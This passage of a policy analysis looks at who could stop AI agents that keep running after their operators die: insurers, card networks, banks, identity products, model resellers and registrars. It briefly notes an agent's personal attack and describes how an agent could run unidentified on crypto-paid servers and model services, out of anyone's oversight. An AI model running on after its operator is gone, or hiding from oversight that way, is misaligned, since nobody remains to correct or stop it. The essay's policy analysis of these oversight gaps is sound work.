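a·H·[d + (1 − d)·r]

As before, a·H is the harm the provider avoids paying for. The provider pays a share d of each claim itself, and a share r of the insurer's saving comes back as a lower premium.

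Suppose a·H is $5,000. An uninsured provider would search, because searching broke even at $3,780. If insurance pays 90% of each claim and the insurer returns half of what it saves when the provider searches, the provider gains only $2,750 per account from searching, so it stops. The insurer would have to return about 73% of its saving to keep the provider searching. Ning's finding that security scores barely affected premiums suggests this could be difficult. The insurer could instead make searching a condition of cover, as cyber insurers often do with extra sign-in checks, as long as it could tell whether the provider was searching.

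The type of liability also matters. If a provider had to pay only when it failed to search properly, its insurer might find it cheaper to improve the paperwork than the search. One automatic email a year and a tidy log could be enough to defend a lawsuit, even if they helped find hardly anyone. Trout argues that this is less of a problem under stricter liability, because the insurer pays for the harm however good the records look.

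Insurers could also respond to greater liability by excluding it from coverage, as many have done with AI. The largest providers might not use an outside insurer. Trout expects companies such as Microsoft to meet a broad insurance requirement through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Refunds made searching profitable in the earlier example, but insurance probably wouldn't cover them, since liability policies usually don't pay for fees a company has to give back.

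Compulsory insurance could make the most difference for small hosts. Suppose a host with $50,000 in assets has a one in 1,000 chance each year of owing a victim $1 million. It can't lose more than it owns, so the risk costs it an average of $50 a year. An insurer that had to pay the full amount would need to charge at least $1,000 a year. If the insurer gave a discount for searching, the host would have a reason to search that liability alone hadn't given it.

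There is little political movement in this direction. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's latest law on large AI companies focuses on reporting risks, whereas a bill vetoed in 2024 would have made companies liable for harm. Trout proposes compulsory insurance, but only for a few leading AI developers and only against catastrophes. An insurer covering thousands of small hosts would probably ask each one a question or two about silent customers and seldom check the answers until somebody made a claim.

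## Could card networks, software platforms or model developers do it instead?

Hosting and inference providers rely on other companies to collect payments, supply models and register their customers' web addresses. Some of these companies could stop an abandoned agent, or make the provider look for it, if they had a reason to act and knew the operator had gone.

### How a payment survives a new card

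A card's expiry date looks like a natural limit on how long a dead operator's payments can last. But Visa and Mastercard both run services that keep payments going after a bank replaces a card. Visa describes how its version, Visa Account Updater, works:

1. The customer's bank replaces an expired or lost card and sends the new number and expiry date to Visa.
2. The provider, or the bank that handles its card payments, asks Visa whether the customer's stored details have changed.
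3. Visa returns the new details.
4. The provider updates its records and charges the new card.

The customer doesn't have to do anything. Visa (2016) advertised this to merchants in a fact sheet, writing that the service "reduces the opportunity for service cancellation".

In the earlier example, the dead operator's card had two years left, and the estate lost $7,200. The bank might well renew the card, because the $300 monthly payments make it look as if somebody is using it. If the new card lasted three years, the estate could lose another $10,800. Not every bank and merchant takes part, though. Visa reports the highest participation in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Italy and Greece.

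According to *Upcoming Billing Change*, a notice from the payment company TabaPay, Mastercard now charges merchants nine cents for each recurring payment that uses old card details if the bank reported the change at least ten days earlier. The fee took effect in the United States in April 2026 and in Canada in June.

Updating services can also help end payments, because banks use them to report closed accounts. If an executor tells the bank about a death and the bank closes the account, the provider can learn of the closure through the service, though not the reason for it. A provider that sees a closed account and gets no reply to its emails has good grounds for pausing the server. Mastercard's nine-cent fee also applies to attempts to charge a closed account, which gives the provider a very small incentive to check for closures.

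Since July 2023, Visa has also let banks stop sending a customer's new details to a particular merchant, for example after a report of fraud. This doesn't block payments, but the merchant then has to get the new details from the customer.

### Reminders that monthly customers don't get

Merchants also have to follow the networks' rules if they want to accept cards. For subscriptions billed every six months or less often, Mastercard (2022) requires merchants to send a reminder, with instructions for cancelling, between seven and 30 days before each payment. The provider in the example bills monthly, so it doesn't have to send these reminders. If it charged $3,600 once a year, it would have to send one before each payment.

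For monthly subscriptions, Mastercard recommends that merchants send a receipt after every payment, but it requires this only of those that have spent at least four months in its programme for monitoring high levels of disputed payments or fraud. Dead customers don't dispute payments, so charging them wouldn't put a provider in the programme unless their executors complained.

Mastercard's *Revised Standards for Subscription/Recurring Payments and Negative Option Billing Merchants* (2022) explains that the rules apply equally to business customers, an advantage over the new British rules, which leave out freelancers and companies. But Mastercard's rules treat a customer's silence as consent. If a reminder bounces because the customer's email address no longer works, the merchant has still complied as long as it made a good-faith effort. The rules therefore let a provider ignore a bounced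 email, even though it is one of the better signs that a customer has gone.

Visa has had rules for subscription merchants since 2011, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions, which describes an update focused on free trials and introductory offers that turn into paid subscriptions. The update could prevent some forgotten accounts, but it wouldn't help with an operator who signed up deliberately and died three years later.

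The card networks could go much further. Mastercard, for example, could require merchants to stop charging a customer whose reminders bounce and who hasn't signed in for a year. The banks that handle merchants' payments would have a reason to enforce this, because Mastercard can penalise them if those merchants break its rules. The requirement would apply to hosts in many countries without any new laws.

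Mastercard's motive for doing so is less clear. It earns money from payments and hopes agents will make many more of them. In June 2026, it launched a payment service for agents with support from more than 30 companies, including Cloudflare and Stripe (Mastercard, 2026). It expects agents to trade with each other continuously, sometimes for tiny amounts. A rule that required a human to respond repeatedly would make that service less attractive.

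### What the customer's bank can see

The bank that issued the card has better information than the provider. If the operator also used the card for groceries and petrol, the bank would see those purchases stop while the hosting payments continued. Einav and colleagues used card records to see when customers had stopped using their cards, so such a check is possible. The check would work badly for a freelancer who kept a separate card for software, because that card would look the same before and after the freelancer's death.

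The bank may also have a financial reason to look. Suppose it earns 2% of each payment, or $6 a month from the $300 agent. With a credit card, the bank lends the operator $300 every month, and if the operator dies and the estate has no money, it may not get that back. One unpaid month would cancel out more than four years of earnings. The bank takes the same risk when it issues a credit card to a company that later dissolves.

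A bank has less reason to worry about a debit card, because the payments come out of the customer's own money. It also won't notice a problem with a credit card if the balance is paid off automatically from a bank account with enough money in it. A wealthy operator's agent could therefore run longer than a poor operator's, even if both banks were equally careful.

### A named person for every agent

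Several companies sell software that helps businesses keep track of their agents. Microsoft's Entra, for example, controls who can sign in to a company's systems, and its Agent ID product gives agents their own identities. Microsoft requires each agent identity to have a sponsor, who decides whether to renew or remove it. The sponsor can be one person or a group, but a group is safer because its members are unlikely to all resign at once.

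Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* says that if a sponsor leaves, Entra automatically makes the sponsor's manager responsible for the agent. Simform, a consultancy, disputes this, saying that an administrator has to set up the transfer in advance and that the departing employee's record has to name a manager. In its example, a finance manager builds an agent and later resigns. If nobody has set up the transfer, the agent keeps running under the former employee's name.

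Simform is probably right that companies shouldn't rely on the automatic transfer. Microsoft lists the transfer as a task that administrators can choose to add when an employee leaves. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* suggests instead that the transfer happens anyway, but "silently" unless the company has set up notifications. After a silent transfer, the manager might not know about the agent.

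Microsoft has since added policies that require sponsors to reconfirm an agent periodically, according to Entradiff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Like Google's check for inactive project owners, these policies check for people rather than machine activity. Companies have good reason to buy such products. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Kristin Lowery of the security firm Optiv, who says many organisations have no reliable inventory of where their agents operate. Optiv sells security services, but the Cloud Security Alliance's survey found much the same problem.

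All these products depend on a customer that still exists. An operating company pays for Entra because a forgotten agent could leak its data or damage its systems. After the company dissolves, it has no administrator to act on a warning, no manager to inherit the agent, and nobody to pay for a search for its agents. The products also suit freelancers poorly, because a freelancer has no manager to take over an agent.

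Even if Entra disabled an abandoned agent's identity, the agent would mainly lose access to the company's systems. A server and model calls bought elsewhere could keep running, and the card could keep being charged. If the company also rented its server from Microsoft, Microsoft could connect the missing sponsor to the bill, but it would then have the same reason as any other host to leave the account alone.

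### Developers whose models other companies sell

An operator can buy calls to a model from a cloud company instead of from the model's developer. The cloud company then usually has the customer's billing details and sign-in records. The developer receives part of the revenue but may know very little about the person behind the account.

A model developer has some power over resellers, because it decides who may sell its model and on what terms. Developers commonly use their contracts with resellers to apply their usage policies to the resellers' customers, though these policies are mostly about harmful uses. A developer could also require resellers to contact any operator who had been silent for a year. To check compliance, it would need regular reports from resellers or the right to audit them.

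The developer would also lose its share of the revenue from each abandoned account that a reseller closed. If only one developer imposed the requirement, resellers might promote a competitor's model that was easier to sell. The developer's best reason to act is probably to protect its reputation, but this incentive is weak when an agent switches between several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun did.

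Developers have even less control over open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download and run. If another company runs the model on its own machines, the developer doesn't see the calls and may earn nothing from them. The developer could use the licence to require companies to look for abandoned customers, but it would struggle to find out who was breaking the terms and couldn't take back the copies people already had.

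### A duty that applies to every competitor

To sell web addresses with common endings such as .com, domain registrars must all accept the same basic contract with ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system. A change to ICANN's policies can therefore impose the same duty on all of them, so that no registrar has to be stricter than its rivals.

A registrar currently has to assess a domain that somebody reports for phishing or malware, but it doesn't have to check the customer's other domains. A criminal with 50 phishing sites may therefore lose only one at a time. ICANN's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report*, published in August 2026, proposes requiring registrars to investigate related domains once they have good evidence that a customer registered a domain for abuse. Related domains might belong to the same account or share technical features.

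The proposed duty has limits:

- Registrars would have to check only the domains they manage themselves, using information they can already reasonably get.
- They wouldn't have to search all their customers' domains routinely.
- The duty wouldn't apply when hackers had taken over an honest customer's domain.
- A registrar that sold through resellers would remain responsible for making sure the checks happened.

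The rule on resellers would be a useful model for AI developers, since it stops a company from avoiding a duty by selling through somebody else.

The checks could find a lot of abuse. CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations* reports that researchers found associated domains for 56.4% of the malicious registrations they studied. The checks may cost registrars little, since OpenSRS, part of the registrar Tucows, says that Tucows and many others already do them. That may also help explain why the proposal has got this far.

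CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* describes broad support for the checks in the public comments, but also concern about mistakes. Two domains can share a server or a naming pattern without having the same owner. One group wants ICANN to measure false positives and count how many domains registrars later reinstate. The proposal isn't binding yet and still needs approval from ICANN's policy council and board.

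Even if ICANN adopts the proposal, a registrar would have to investigate only after finding or receiving evidence of abuse. ICANN's definition of abuse covers malware, phishing and a few similar threats, so neither a quiet agent with a dead operator nor a personal attack like MJ Rathbun's would trigger a check. The proposal mainly shows that competitors can accept a shared duty to look beyond the original complaint. Hosting and inference providers have no equivalent of ICANN, and the card networks' rules are probably the closest thing to a contract they all share.

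### Agents that open their own accounts

In 2026, some providers began letting agents sign up and pay for services. Cloudflare (2026) announced in April that an agent could open an account, start a paid subscription, buy a domain and put a website online. A person still has to be signed in to Stripe, a payment company, and accept Cloudflare's terms. Stripe then vouches for the person's identity and pays without showing the agent the card number.

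By default, Stripe limits the agent to $100 a month with any one provider. This would greatly reduce the damage from a runaway agent, but an abandoned one could still spend $300 a month across three providers. Stripe checks that a person is present at the start, and nothing in the announcement suggests it checks again.

Cloudflare also offers temporary accounts that need no sign-up. According to Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, an agent can put a program online immediately and give its operator a link to claim the account. If nobody claims it within 60 minutes, Cloudflare deletes it. Abandoned accounts need almost exactly this rule, because it ends the service unless a person asks to keep it. But Cloudflare applies it before the customer starts paying, and the account becomes permanent once somebody claims it.

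Other companies don't require a person at any stage:

| Company | What an agent can buy | How it pays |
|---|---|---|
| EQVPS | A server, from $3 a month | Prepaid cryptocurrency |
| AgentMetal | A server, which it can also renew | Cryptocurrency or card |
| Venice | Calls to AI models | Prepaid cryptocurrency |
| Alchemy | Blockchain data | Cryptocurrency, topped up automatically |

The details come from the companies' own descriptions, which don't show how many agents have signed up this way. In *AI agents can now use Alchemy autonomously, no humans required*, Crawford promises "no contracts, no approval process, and no waiting".

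An agent could run on the cheapest EQVPS server and buy model calls from Venice. If it woke every half hour, it would spend about $70 a month by the earlier estimate, so $600 in its wallet would last roughly eight months. Neither company would need to know the operator's name, so neither could check it against a register of deaths, and neither could phone the operator.

These accounts do have one advantage over a stored card, since no bank will send the wallet a replacement that keeps the payments going.

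### Who has both the motive and the means?

The customer's bank is the only one of these companies with both the means and a motive to stop the payments, and its motive is strong only when it is lending the money. It may hear about the death from the family, it can see whether the customer still uses the card, and it can refuse the next payment. The provider would then shut down the server for non-payment without searching for abandoned customers.

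The card networks could make banks more effective by changing how merchants receive updated card details. If a card had been used only for recurring payments in the year before it expired, the bank could withhold the new card's details from merchants until the customer used it. Visa already lets banks block updates to individual merchants, which means that much of the necessary system exists.

For the $300 agent, this would stop the payments after the 24 months left on the original card, instead of after 60 months with a three-year replacement. It would inconvenience living people who keep a card only for subscriptions, since they would have to use the new card or enter its details themselves. Merchants would probably object more strongly than customers, because Einav and colleagues found that many subscribers leave when they get a new card.
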